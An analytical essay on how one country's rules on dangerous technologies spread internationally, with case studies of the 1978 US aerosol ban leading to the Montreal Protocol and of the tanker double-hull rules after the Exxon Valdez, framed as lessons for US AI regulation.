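# When One Country's Rules on a Dangerous Technology Become International, and What That Means for a US AI Framework

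## How a national rule becomes an international one

Governments regulate dangerous technologies mainly through national law, and many international agreements on them began as one country's law. In 1978 the United States banned most aerosol sprays that used chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that limits the same chemicals. Other national rules did not lead to international agreement. Few countries copied American controls on encryption exports, and the United States and the European Union have long regulated genetically modified crops in incompatible ways.

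The same problem now arises for artificial intelligence. If the United States restricts its developers of the most capable models, other states may adopt matching rules or treat American restraint as a chance to catch up. China's choice matters most. Political scientists have studied the general problem since the 1990s, mostly in finance, environmental protection and consumer goods, and they disagree about what determines whether other states follow.

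### What counts as spread

A unilateral rule is a law, regulation, export condition or declared halt that one state adopts without waiting for others. The EU counts as one state here because it legislates for its whole market. An international regime is a set of rules that several states have agreed to follow, through a treaty, common standards or a suppliers' agreement, in which exporting countries set the same conditions of sale.

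A unilateral rule can also spread without any such agreement. De facto spread means firms follow one state's rule abroad even though no other state has enacted it. De jure spread means other states adopt the rule, or one much like it, in their own law or in a treaty.

The EU's cosmetics rules have spread both de facto and de jure. The EU keeps binding lists of permitted and prohibited ingredients, while the United States leaves most cosmetics to industry self-regulation. *Governing Lipitor and Listerine* (Bach and Newman 2008) reports that the rules spread de facto because many American firms found it cheaper to use EU formulas everywhere than to mix different products for different markets. The rules also spread de jure. In 2003 the ten members of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, copied the EU's lists into their own law, and in 2007 China banned many of the substances that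 the EU prohibits.

When a rule spreads only de facto, a firm that follows it out of convenience can stop at any time without breaking any law at home. The rule also reaches only firms that sell into the regulated market, so a state laboratory or a company that serves only its own country has no reason to comply.

### Five routes

A company that sells in many countries often finds it cheaper to make one version of a product than several. If it also cannot afford to leave the strictest large market, it builds everything to that market's rule. Bradford (2015), in *Exporting standards*, calls the European version of this the Brussels Effect, which requires no action by governments outside the EU.

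Firms that already have to follow a strict rule want their foreign competitors to follow it too. Bach and Newman (2005), in *Even Giants Need a Club*, credit this point to the political scientist David Vogel, who distinguished the "pull" of a large market from the "push" of domestic interests that campaign to extend the rule abroad. Foreign producers who want to keep their access to the large market may then lobby their own governments to adopt the stricter standard, turning a de facto standard into law.

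The state that moved first can threaten to close its market. *Baptists and Bootleggers for the Environment* (DeSombre 1995) examines 13 American laws that used import restrictions, or the threat of them, to make other countries adopt conservation measures.

Some states copy a foreign rule because it has already been tested and drafting their own would take years. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett distinguish four ways in which one country's choice affects another's: coercion, competition, learning and emulation. Copying a ready model is learning when officials have seen the rule work, and emulation when they follow what respected states do. In practice the motives are hard to separate. In 1980 only 11 of the 67 countries with stock exchanges banned insider trading, the use of confidential information to buy or sell shares. By 1998, 83 of 97 did. Several had modelled their regulators on the American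 Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which suggests imitation, but Bach and Newman point out that the SEC had also floated barring from American markets anyone who refused to waive foreign legal privileges. Germany resisted a ban until 1994.

Markets do little to spread rules between military rivals, because neither side depends on selling to the other. Instead, one state stops an activity and waits to see whether the other does too, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear tests. Each may prefer mutual restraint to an open race, but would gain even more by continuing in secret while the other stopped. Mutual restraint therefore lasts only as long as each side can see what the other is doing.

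### When others gain by refusing

Simmons (2001), in *The International Politics of Harmonization*, offers an explanation of why one rule spreads with hardly any pressure while another needs years of it. The explanation draws on financial regulation, which the United States dominated alongside Britain. Simmons takes the American rule as given. Domestic politics produces it, and the American market is so large that regulators keep it even when other countries do not follow. What happens next depends on whether other states gain by copying the rule and whether the United States suffers if they do not.

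How much a country gains from copying a rule depends on how the rule affects the profits of firms elsewhere. Some rules make countries without them look like risky places to do business, which gives those countries a reason to adopt them too. Other rules raise profits for firms in countries without them. A ban on lending to a particular country, for example, raises the return for anyone who still lends to it. When American regulators have not approved a drug that Mexican regulators consider safe, Mexican sellers profit from its absence in the United States. A restriction can therefore tempt others to defy it, and the temptation grows with each state that joins because fewer suppliers remain to share the business. This is one of the literature's most important points for AI, because a state that forbids its companies to sell a certain kind of model leaves the customers to whoever will serve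 them.

The first mover should be willing to press other states until the political effort outweighs the harm it expects from their refusal. If it can isolate the source of that harm, a bilateral deal is enough. If the business moves from one lax country to the next, the state has more reason to build an international body that monitors every country. Simmons combined the two questions into four situations and tested each on one area of finance.

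| | The first mover suffers badly if others refuse | The first mover suffers little |
|---|---|---|
| **Others gain by copying** | Bank capital rules: market pressure does most of the work, and an international body supplies information and training | Accounting rules for listed companies: firms adjust one by one, and an international body lends legitimacy at most |
| **Others gain by refusing** | Money laundering: dominant states apply pressure through a body that inspects and punishes | Information-sharing between securities regulators: little harmonisation, and no strong international body |

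Bank capital rules set how much of its own money a bank must hold against losses. Banks lend heavily to one another, so a failure abroad could spread to the United States, and Washington therefore cared how other countries regulated their banks. Foreign regulators also wanted the rule because other banks took it as a sign that a bank was safe to deal with. The Federal Reserve and the Bank of England agreed on a common approach, and in December 1987 the central banks of the G-10, a group of leading financial powers, adopted guidelines. By 1994 all 129 countries in one survey had capital requirements of some kind, and 92 per cent of them used a similar weighting for risk. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, mostly ran conferences and training courses. Simmons acknowledges that the survey figures may be exaggerated and that nobody yet knew how well the new adopters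 would enforce their rules.

The history of money laundering rules was very different. In 1986 the United States was the only country that treated money laundering as a crime. Bank secrecy brought profitable business to Switzerland, Liechtenstein and Luxembourg, and strict American reporting rules probably made that secrecy more valuable. Congress first tried to act alone. The Kerry Amendment of 1988 told the Treasury to negotiate with foreign countries so that their banks would record cash deposits above $10,000, and it allowed the president to cut uncooperative banks off from the American clearing system, through which banks settle dollar payments. The threat had little effect. The Treasury itself opposed the measure, and there were fears of retaliation against American banks and of rival clearing systems abroad.

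In 1989 the industrialised countries created the Financial Action Task Force, whose members inspect one another's laws and can shame or expel a member that falls short. Turkey, for several years the only member without a law against money laundering, adopted one under that pressure. A state that resists the rules because it profits from defying them also profits from hiding its defiance, so members inspect one another rather than rely on each state's word. Even so, when Simmons wrote, few countries had accepted the American practice of reporting every large cash transaction.

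In accounting, the United States hardly had to act. The SEC required foreign companies listed on American exchanges to restate their accounts under American rules, which sometimes changed their results sharply. Daimler-Benz's 1993 profit of 615 million marks became a loss of 1.8 billion. Companies paid the one-off cost because they wanted American capital. Poor accounting elsewhere did the United States little harm, and the country gave the international accounting committee little support.

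By Simmons's own account, information-sharing between securities regulators fits her theory worst. She expected little harmonisation, because foreign regulators had reason to guard their firms' secrets and fraud cases did the United States only limited damage. Yet American regulators had more than ninety bilateral agreements and similar arrangements on record by the end of 1997. She concluded that she had probably underestimated the damage. This is a real weakness in the theory, as she concedes. Nobody has a good way to measure in advance how much foreign refusal will harm the first mover, and a defender of the theory can always revise the estimate afterwards. The theory is also limited by its assumption of one dominant centre, which finance in the 1990s came close to having. A state that faces a rival of comparable size may find it harder to keep a burdensome rule.

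### Baptists, bootleggers and credible threats

Simmons explains when a dominant state has reason to apply pressure. Elizabeth DeSombre asked when the United States actually does so, and when the pressure works. Her 2000 book, *Domestic Sources of International Environmental Policy*, covers American rules on endangered species, air pollution and ocean fisheries. Stevis (2001) lays out its argument in a review.

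DeSombre first examined attempts to push a domestic rule abroad, which she identified through acts of Congress. She found that every attempt was driven by both environmental harm and American industry's wish to see its competitors bear the same costs. In no case could environmentalists or industry advance an attempt without engaging the other's interests. She calls the partners Baptists and bootleggers, after the preachers and illegal distillers who both favoured American bans on liquor sales. A domestic rule puts American firms at a disadvantage, so the firms ask for import restrictions, and the environmentalists supply a public reason for what would otherwise look like protectionism.

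Many attempts fail, so DeSombre compared three reasons why a foreign government might give in. It might think the rule legitimate, have an environmental interest of its own, or fear the consequences of refusal. Legitimacy explained little, because rules with multilateral backing fared no better than others. Environmental self-interest did not explain much either, though she cautions that her method selects contested cases, and a state that already wanted the rule would hardly need a threat. The best predictor of success was a credible threat combined with market power in the resource at issue, relative to the target's cost of complying. A US ban on fish imports, for example, threatens only countries that sell fish to Americans. The ozone rules were the clearest success among her cases, while the effort to make other states regulate tuna fishing in their own waters failed.

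Industry also matters because a threat is credible when someone at home stands to profit from it being carried out and will insist that the government do so. Stevis objects that this account almost leaves out the state, even though a government may not want its own sanctions to succeed if they endanger a wider order that it values more. He cites nuclear power, where state agencies have taken the lead rather than industrial lobbies. His objection is strong for any technology with military uses.

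### Great powers and the capacity to regulate

Trade threats work less well against an equal, and Daniel Drezner built his theory around that situation. In a 2007 Cato Unbound essay summarising his book *All Politics Is Global*, he defines great powers as governments that regulate very large internal markets, and counts only two, the United States and the EU. He argues that the rest of the world follows, willingly or not, when the two agree on a rule, and that coordination stays incomplete when they disagree. He considers a "bargaining core", a range of outcomes that both prefer to no agreement, necessary and sufficient for effective global rules.

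Whether such an overlap exists depends on adjustment costs, which are the costs to a state and its firms of switching to a new rule. Globalisation raises the rewards of common rules but, in Drezner's view, hardly lowers these costs. They are highest in mature sectors that cannot move, such as farming, where producers cannot take their land abroad and so fight the change through politics.

When the great powers disagree, each may promote its own rule, and the rest of the world divides between them. Drezner's example of such rival standards is genetically modified crops. The powers may instead sign what he calls sham standards, which Raustiala, in Cato Unbound's *Globalization and Global Governance* (2007), describes as rules so loose and ambiguous that they have no real effect. When the great powers agree but poorer states object, the great powers can work through a club. After the financial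 crises of the 1990s, the United States and the EU used the Financial Stability Forum, a small body in which developing countries could not block them.

In a 2007 review of *All Politics Is Global*, Jonathan Bach (not the Bach who wrote with Newman) argued that the book's theory implies agreement will get harder as China and India become great powers. He also noted that the evidence was thin, since it came from a handful of unfinished cases in a world that had had two great markets for only twenty or thirty years. Adjustment costs raise the same difficulty as Simmons's harms, because an analyst who infers them from a failure to agree cannot then use them to explain that failure.

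Bach and Newman had answered an earlier version of Drezner's theory in 2005. They accept that size matters and deny that it is enough. A large market gives a state latent power, and regulators turn it into influence through regulatory capacity, the ability to formulate, monitor and enforce rules at home. Market size sets how much a foreign firm could lose. The likelihood that it will lose anything depends on whether a regulator can discover the breach and act on it. Capacity in turn has three parts, which Bach and Newman multiply instead of adding:

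capacity = expertise × coherence × sanctioning power

Coherence means that one body can speak for the whole jurisdiction, and sanctioning power includes the legal authority to shut a firm out. Capacity is the product of expertise, coherence and sanctioning power, so a regulator that scores zero on any of them has no capacity. Suppose, with invented scores between 0 and 1, that one regulator has middling expertise and coherence (0.5 each) but strong sanctioning power (0.8). Its capacity is 0.20. A regulator with more expertise and coherence (0.8 each) but weak sanctioning power (0.2) has a capacity of only 0.13.

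Their evidence comes from two fields. In securities, the SEC began to export its rules successfully between 1983 and 1991, even as the American lead in market size over Europe's main exchanges shrank from almost five to one to less than two to one. Europe won its main concessions around 2002, when the ratio had settled near two and a half to one but European regulators had learned to act together. In data privacy, the EU had a much smaller online economy than the United States, yet nearly thirty countries adopted rules similar to its 1995 directive, which let European regulators block transfers of personal data to countries without adequate laws. The United States had several agencies with partial claims to privacy policy and none in charge of it. The result was different where American capacity was strong. American officials could deny landing rights to airlines, and they obtained European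 passenger records despite the directive, though with limits that the EU negotiated.

The privacy case is less damaging to Drezner's argument than it looks. Bach and Newman measure market size by online commerce, while Drezner measures it by the whole internal market, and by that measure the EU was roughly equal to the US. They also judge the outcome differently. Drezner asks whether the great powers agreed, and he lists data privacy among the areas where convergence was limited at best. Bach and Newman ask whether one power won over everyone else. They point to Japan, Canada and Australia, which left the American model for the European one, and to the American companies that accepted European rules to keep doing business in Europe. Both descriptions are accurate. Drezner's test matters more for a technology in which two great powers do most of the dangerous work, because matching laws in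 thirty smaller countries would not make up for the absence of the second power.

Still, market size alone cannot explain the EU's regulatory influence. Young argues in *The European Union as a Global Regulator* that this influence varies systematically, but the EU's overall market is the same size whichever rule is at issue.

### Leverage, verification and time

A comparison of past cases has to start with the first mover's leverage, meaning its control over access to a market, or over a supply, that other states needed. A country's overall economic weight is a poor guide to this leverage. DeSombre's fisheries cases show that leverage has to bear on the product in question and outweigh the target's cost of complying. Where a rule spread without leverage, other states probably copied it because doing so benefited them, or was at least a small burden.

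What one party can check about another also matters. A laboratory can find a banned ingredient by testing a jar from any shop, but no such test shows that a bank deposit came from crime, so governments that wanted to police such deposits had to inspect one another's laws and banks. Verification of this kind matters most where Simmons finds the strongest temptation to cheat. If Bach and Newman are right that a threat works only when the other side expects to be caught, leverage depends on verification too.

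A national rule can take many years to become an international one. Bans on insider trading took most of two decades to spread from a sixth of countries with stock markets to more than four-fifths. Part of the delay occurs because regulatory agencies develop slowly, and officials facing a new problem must rely on institutions that predate it. Bach and Newman add that new markets at the technological frontier often have no domestic regulation. A ten-year lag may do little harm if the product stays the same, but if it changes every few months, governments can end up agreeing on rules for something that nobody makes any more. Simmons found that financial regulators had mostly avoided formal treaties for this reason. Instead, they met in small groups, worked briefly on narrow questions, and settled for agreements that were not legally binding.

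## The 1978 aerosol ban and the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol came nine years after the United States banned aerosol sprays containing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). For most of that time the large European producers refused to follow, and for part of it American officials doubted their own rule.

CFCs are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that do not burn, corrode metal or poison people. Manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators, propel sprays, make plastic foam and clean electronic parts. Rain and other natural processes clear most pollutants from the lower atmosphere in about a week, but CFCs are so stable that nothing there removes them, and they last for up to 120 years (Nangle, *Stratospheric Ozone*, 1989). They slowly rise into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. Each chlorine atom can destroy many ozone molecules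 because it emerges from the reaction unchanged. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed this mechanism in 1974. Ozone absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation, so a thinner ozone layer means more skin cancer and cataracts and can lower crop yields. Because CFCs spread around the globe, a country that stopped using them would still lose ozone to other countries' emissions.

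### Sweden, the United States and their few followers

American consumers began buying fewer aerosol sprays before Congress acted, and in 1975 the consumer products company Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported in *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) that CFC emissions from American aerosols fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977. In March 1978 the EPA and two other agencies ordered an end to "non-essential" CFC sprays. Chemical companies had to stop making CFCs for these sprays that October, and manufacturers had to stop filling the cans with CFCs in December. The agencies exempted some medical inhalers and a few industrial products. The rule cost little because many companies had already switched to other gases or to hand pumps.

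Sweden had announced a similar ban on 23 January 1978, the first country to do so according to the science news site EarthSky, and began to phase it in during June 1979. EPA administrator Russell Train was already preparing a rule in 1976, so the Swedish decision did not prompt the American one. In *Statement at a Public Meeting on Chlorofluorocarbons* (1976), Train described asking NATO countries that October to adopt matching policies. Sweden also had little power over foreign producers, since a chemical company could lose every Swedish customer with little effect on its total sales.

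In the mid-1970s the United States accounted for nearly half of world CFC use, according to *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2007). Train put the US share of production of the two main types, CFC-11 and CFC-12, at about 40 per cent and Western Europe's at 37 per cent. DuPont, the largest producer, had more than half of American capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe 1997).

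Yet few large producers followed the American ban. At a meeting in Oslo in April 1980, the EPA's deputy administrator could name only Sweden, Norway and Canada as countries with bans in place or about to start. The nine members of the European Economic Community had agreed to cut aerosol use by 30 per cent from 1976 levels and to limit investment in new plants (Blum, 1980, *Statement at International Meeting on Chlorofluorocarbons*).

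The American market had so little influence abroad because producers built CFC plants close to their main customers, as the chemicals were cheap to buy but expensive to ship. Britain's Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) and France's Atochem could keep supplying European spray makers whatever American law required. They had no reason to follow the American rule at home, and they even gained from American restraint. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that DuPont and other American manufacturers lost 20 per cent of the global market because of the ban. The ban also left them with spare capacity, which kept their prices from rising in real terms for more than a decade.

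European governments shared their producers' view. CFC exports earned Britain foreign currency, and ICI strongly influenced the British position. Most European voters paid little attention to the issue, and their leaders considered the science speculative.

### American doubts and a treaty without limits

In Oslo, Blum also announced a plan to hold American production of CFCs for all uses at its 1979 level, about 551 million pounds a year. The EPA never completed the rule. In 1982 and 1983 the National Academy of Sciences reported that ozone loss would probably be 2 to 4 per cent, below earlier estimates of 10 to 15 per cent, and the Reagan administration was reluctant to introduce new regulation. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes. Many Americans also seem to have thought that the aerosol ban had solved the problem. In 1982 members of the American delegation to the international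 talks said that if they had known in 1977 what they knew now, they would not have banned aerosols.

New leaders at the EPA changed course in 1983, and the United States began asking other countries to ban CFC aerosols too. Sunstein points out that this would have cost Americans little because they had already given up the sprays. American industry still objected because it feared that a treaty on aerosols would lead to limits on refrigerants and foams. The Europeans refused. In 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which committed them to do research and share information. It contained no limits on CFCs because the governments could not agree on a worldwide aerosol ban.

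### The ozone hole and the threat of a second American rule

In May 1985, soon after the Vienna agreement, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40 per cent since 1957. Satellite data confirmed the loss. No model had predicted such a large or rapid loss. The public was alarmed, although scientists disagreed about whether chlorine or natural processes had caused it.

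American law added to the pressure. In 1977 Congress had instructed the EPA to regulate any substance the agency could reasonably expect to damage the ozone layer and endanger health. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the EPA in 1984 for failing to follow up on its 1980 proposal. A settlement required the EPA to propose regulations by May 1987 or explain why it would not. The deadline later moved to December. By 1986 EPA officials were saying publicly that only an immediate 85 per cent cut in production would stop chlorine from accumulating.

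DuPont reviewed its position that summer. Two of its scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, ran models similar to those in a 1985 World Meteorological Organization report. They found that growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. Steed also believed that strict domestic regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted. In September 1986 DuPont endorsed an international limit on CFC production. Its rivals had expected it to keep opposing limits. Falkner, in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, credits the company with single-handedly destroying the industry's united front.

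DuPont favoured a freeze at existing levels and a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA was pressing for a phase-out within 10. To DuPont, a moderate treaty that bound European companies was better than a strict American law that did not.

Congress made the severe law look likely. Two Senate bills in 1987 proposed eliminating 95 per cent of CFCs, and the Senate voted 80 to 2 for a resolution urging President Reagan to seek deep international cuts. When John Chafee, one of the sponsors, asked at a hearing that May whether the bills were helping the talks, the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, said they were. Foreign manufacturers also had to consider their access to American customers, as DeSombre's account of credible trade threats would predict.

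By March 1987 American negotiators were calling for a freeze followed by cuts of up to 95 per cent. The administration's budget office resisted deep cuts until the Council of Economic Advisers found that the benefits would far outweigh the costs. The Europeans wanted only a freeze, and the two sides settled on a 50 per cent cut. On 16 September 1987 governments adopted *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that deplete the Ozone Layer*. Twenty-four of them signed at once, including the United States, Japan and the main European producers, but China and India did not.

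### From American leverage to treaty leverage

The Protocol required its parties to freeze CFCs at 1986 levels from July 1989, cut them by 20 per cent from July 1993 and halve them from July 1998. Separate limits applied to halons, related chemicals in fire extinguishers. Each country could decide which CFCs to give up first, because the treaty limits a weighted total:

calculated production = the sum of (amount of each chemical × its ozone-depleting weight)

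calculated consumption = calculated production + imports − exports

A country that makes 100 tonnes of CFC-11, which has a weight of 1.0, and 100 tonnes of CFC-113, with a weight of 0.8, has a calculated production of 180.

The consumption formula also helped to isolate countries that stayed outside the treaty. From 1993 a party could no longer subtract exports to non-parties when calculating its consumption, so CFCs sold to them used up its own allowance. Parties also had to ban imports of CFCs from non-parties within a year of the treaty's entry into force. They then had to list products that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, and ban imports of those too unless they objected to the list. Within five years they had to decide whether they could extend the restrictions to products made with CFCs but not containing them, which include most electronics.

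The trade bans on products mattered more than the ban on the chemicals. The CFCs in a refrigerator are worth very little compared with the refrigerator, so a country that stayed out to protect a small chemical industry risked losing a much larger export trade. Nangle expected this threat to work well on newly industrialised exporters such as South Korea and Brazil. He expected it to work less well on China and India, which used most of their CFC products at home, although both hoped to export more electronics, and to have little effect on the poorest countries. A non-party that fully complied with the limits could escape the trade bans, so this option was open to Taiwan, which could not join because it was not a member of the United Nations.

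A trade ban works only if most of the market takes part. The Protocol therefore could not enter into force until it had been ratified by at least eleven parties that together accounted for two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986. The United States could not reach that figure with Canada and the Nordic countries alone. Its share of production had probably fallen to about three-tenths by the end of the 1970s, judging by the figures Blum gave in Oslo. The threshold also protected countries that ratified early, since they had no obligations until most other large users had joined. The treaty met the threshold in time to take effect on 1 January 1989.

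Poorer countries needed different terms. India and China argued that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had produced more than 90 per cent of its CFCs. The Protocol gave developing countries an extra ten years to comply as long as they used less than 0.3 kilograms per person each year, about a third of the American rate in 1985. Richer parties could slightly exceed their production limits to supply developing countries, which then had less reason to build plants they would soon have to close.

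Extra time was not enough to bring in developing countries. Their CFC consumption was growing fast, and the treaty would have failed without them. In London in 1990, the industrialised countries agreed to create a fund to help pay for the transition and promised easier access to the new technology. Their refusal to make licensing compulsory protected the patents of DuPont and its competitors. At the same meeting, the parties agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. The treaty had 107 parties by April 1993, according to the EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993).

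### Company figures and air samples

The parties check one another mainly through annual reports. Within nine months of the end of each year, every government must report how much of each controlled chemical it produced, destroyed, imported and exported. The Protocol created no inspectorate, and in 1987 it hardly seemed to need one. Fewer than six large companies dominated world production, and the American industry association already had a reliable system for reporting output, which DuPont had helped build. A trade ban also gives customs officers a reason to look for the chemicals at the border.

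Air measurements provide an independent check. CFCs do not occur in nature, so all the CFC-11 in the air was manufactured. It also lasts for decades and mixes around the globe, so scientists can estimate world emissions from a few remote stations. They compare the change in its measured concentration with the decline they would expect if nobody were making more.

In 2018 this comparison exposed a serious breach. Countries had reported almost no CFC-11 production since 2006, so its concentration should have been falling faster each year as the CFC-11 left in old foam and refrigerators ran down. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) found in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the concentration had fallen at a constant rate from 2002 to 2012 and then at about half that rate. They calculated that emissions had risen by 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes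 a year, from about 54,000 to 67,000.

A change in air circulation could have produced part of this pattern, and the team's more detailed models suggested that the true increase might be as little as half as large. But circulation could not account for all of it. The gap in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had widened by half, which points to a new source in the north. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 had also begun to rise and fall with other industrial gases in air from eastern Asia. Old products were an unlikely source because they would have had to leak twice as fast as before. The team concluded that somebody was making CFC-11 without reporting it.

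Stations in South Korea and Japan, much closer to the source, narrowed the search to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei. Emissions from the region more than doubled between 2008–2012 and 2014–2017, rising by about 7,000 tonnes a year. That increase accounts for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise, according to the environmental news site Dialogue Earth, and scientists could not attribute the rest. Journalists and environmental investigators also found evidence on the ground that production had continued. World emissions then fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to roughly their level before the breach. The timing suggests that plants closed because they were exposed, though air samples cannot confirm the reason.

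The system worked, but slowly. The stations detected the violation even though the extra emissions were less than 4 per cent of the late-1980s peak, but it took more than five years for anyone to publish the finding. By the start of 2020, illegal production had left somewhere between 90,000 and 725,000 extra tonnes of CFC-11 in foams and other products, still to leak out. The range is wide because secret production is hard to reconstruct afterwards.

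### Scientists, DuPont or American self-interest

In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, Haas (1992) gives the main credit to an "epistemic community", a network of atmospheric scientists and officials who shared an understanding of the problem. Drawing on more than 35 interviews, he argues that its members supplied governments and companies with information, persuaded individuals and gained influence over decision-making. American policy followed the science to some extent, weakening when estimates of ozone loss fell and recovering after the ozone hole was discovered. DuPont's own scientists also played an important part in changing the company's position.

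But British and American officials had access to the same research in the early 1980s and reached opposite conclusions. The main decisions of 1986 and 1987 also came before the best evidence. Aircraft measurements firmly tied the ozone hole to chlorine only around the time of the signing, and an international panel confirmed the link in March 1988. Haas partly answers this by calling the network's influence on the United States and DuPont its most important achievement, because those two then changed the choices open to everyone else. His explanation therefore depends on American economic weight as well as on scientists.

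DuPont's commercial interest explains the timing better. CFCs had become a low-margin business and made up only about 2 per cent of the company's sales. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and few competitors had the skill to make them. Customers would not pay that price while the old chemicals were on sale, so DuPont needed governments to create the market. Maxwell and Briscoe show that refrigerator makers could accept the higher price because the coolant was a small part of their costs.

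DuPont's spending suggests that American companies had not already developed substitutes in secret, although European officials suspected they had. DuPont revived its research in 1986 and, according to Falkner, committed more than $30 million in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989, after the treaty had made a market for substitutes likely. The plan did not fully succeed, because electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning instead of buying a new chemical, and Congress taxed the windfall on the remaining CFCs and limited some of the substitutes. DuPont saw an opportunity in regulation it already expected, and it had been content to drop the research when it did not expect regulation.

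Falkner is more persuasive about the years after 1987. Governments never seriously considered developing substitutes themselves, so they relied on the companies to tell them how fast a phase-out could happen. He calls this "technological power", and it helps explain how a 50 per cent cut became a complete ban within three years.

Sunstein argues that national self-interest was the main reason the United States supported the Protocol. His main evidence is an EPA estimate of what the country would gain by meeting the Protocol's limits, either alone or with other countries.

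| | No controls | United States alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | – | $1,373 billion | $3,575 billion |
| Costs to the United States | – | $21 billion | $21 billion |
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

On these figures, the United States would have gained about 65 times what it spent even if no other country had joined. It therefore had no reason to cheat, and its promise to cut CFCs was easy to believe. It still wanted a treaty because, according to the estimates for 2100, acting alone would only have postponed the damage.

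The benefit estimate depends on a forecast of more than five million American skin cancer deaths by 2165 without controls, and on a low discount rate, which gives distant deaths more weight. Daniel Magraw, commenting on a 2008 version of Sunstein's article, doubted that cost-benefit analysis was a reliable method. But even large errors would leave the benefits far above $21 billion. A more serious limitation is that the calculation explains only the American position. European governments faced a similar health risk but saw mainly the costs to their producers. They changed position after the United States had offered a compromise, the trade provisions had made refusal expensive, and their own companies had begun to expect profits from substitutes.

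The 1978 ban explains only a modest part of this outcome. It did not persuade the large European producers, and it did not reduce world output for long, because growth in other uses had brought production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 almost back to its 1974 peak by 1986. It also did little to advance the technology needed for the treaty, since the gases and pumps that replaced CFCs in spray cans were no use in refrigerators. The ozone hole and the lawsuit against the EPA had more influence on when governments acted, and the lawsuit relied on a different American law from the ban.

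The ban mattered mainly because it changed American interests. The United States could now propose an international aerosol ban at almost no cost to itself, and DuPont had lost business to European competitors under a rule that bound only Americans. In 1986 the company expected the US government to regulate again, and this time it wanted the Europeans to face the same limits.

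## Double hulls for oil tankers after the Exxon Valdez

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran onto a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled more than 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress had tried and failed for 15 years to pass a law on oil spills. In August 1990 it passed the Oil Pollution Act, which required double hulls on tankers in American waters and made shipowners liable for far more of the damage from a spill. Nineteen months later other governments agreed on an international hull rule much like the American one, but they did not copy the American liability rules.

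### What the Act required

A single-hull tanker has one layer of steel between its cargo and the sea. A double-hull tanker has a second layer inside the first, along the bottom and sides, with a gap of up to two metres between them. The gap holds seawater as ballast or stays empty, so a rock that tears the outer hull may not reach the oil.

The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998), a study that Congress ordered in the Act, used a model to estimate that a complete switch to double hulls would prevent four in five of the spills caused by collisions and groundings. It would also cut the oil lost in such accidents by two-thirds. Such accidents had accounted for about 70 per cent of the oil spilled from tankers and barges over the previous 15 years, so total spillage would fall by a little under half. Some in the industry argued that a double-hull ship might lose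 more oil than a single-hull one in a serious accident at speed.

Section 4115 of the Act required double hulls on new tankers of more than 5,000 gross tons (a measure of a ship's size, not its cargo) if the owner ordered them after June 1990 or took delivery after January 1994. Existing tankers had to leave American trade when they reached an age limit, which depended on their size and fell over time. Ships with a double bottom or double sides, but not both, could stay five years longer.

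| Gross tons | Age limit in 1995 | Age limit in 2000 | Age limit in 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 to 14,999 | 40 (45) | 35 (40) | 25 (30) |
| 15,000 to 29,999 | 40 (45) | 30 (35) | 25 (30) |
| 30,000 or more | 28 (33) | 23 (28) | 23 (28) |

The figures in parentheses are for ships with a double bottom or double sides. For example, a single-hull tanker of 50,000 gross tons built in 1977 had to leave in 2000, while one of the same size and age with a double bottom could stay until 2005. After 2010 the Act barred single-hull tankers of 5,000 gross tons or more of any age, and after 2015 it barred those with only a double bottom or double sides. Smaller vessels had until 2015.

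Congress left a large gap by allowing single-hull tankers, until 2015, to unload at a deepwater port 18 miles off Louisiana or transfer their oil to smaller ships in designated areas at sea. About 30 per cent of imported crude oil already arrived in these ways.

### One fleet for every market

The United States accounted for about 30 per cent of the world's seaborne oil movements. Its share of world CFC use in the 1970s had been larger, but its aerosol ban influenced few foreign producers, who sold mainly to customers nearby. Tankers, by contrast, work wherever they are hired, and foreign-owned or foreign-registered ships carried more than 99 per cent of US seaborne oil imports.

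An owner who ordered a tanker in 1991 expected to use it for 20 years or more and could not know which routes would pay best. A double hull added 9 to 17 per cent to the building cost and 5 to 13 per cent to running costs. A single hull saved that money but shut the ship out of most American ports for its whole working life, which would also put off later buyers. The owner could have kept one fleet for America and a cheaper one for other countries, but could not then have moved ships freely between routes as freight rates changed.

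Oil buyers could easily absorb the cost. The National Research Council estimated that replacing the world's single-hull fleet and running the new ships for 20 years would cost about $30 billion extra, or 10 cents a barrel. That was at most 1 per cent of the delivered price of oil.

Double-hull ships rose from 4 per cent of the world's tankers in 1990 to 10 per cent in 1994. The international rule covered only ships ordered from July 1993, and large tankers take a year or more to build, so the American law probably explains much of this early growth. Some owners may also have chosen double hulls because they expected the international rule.

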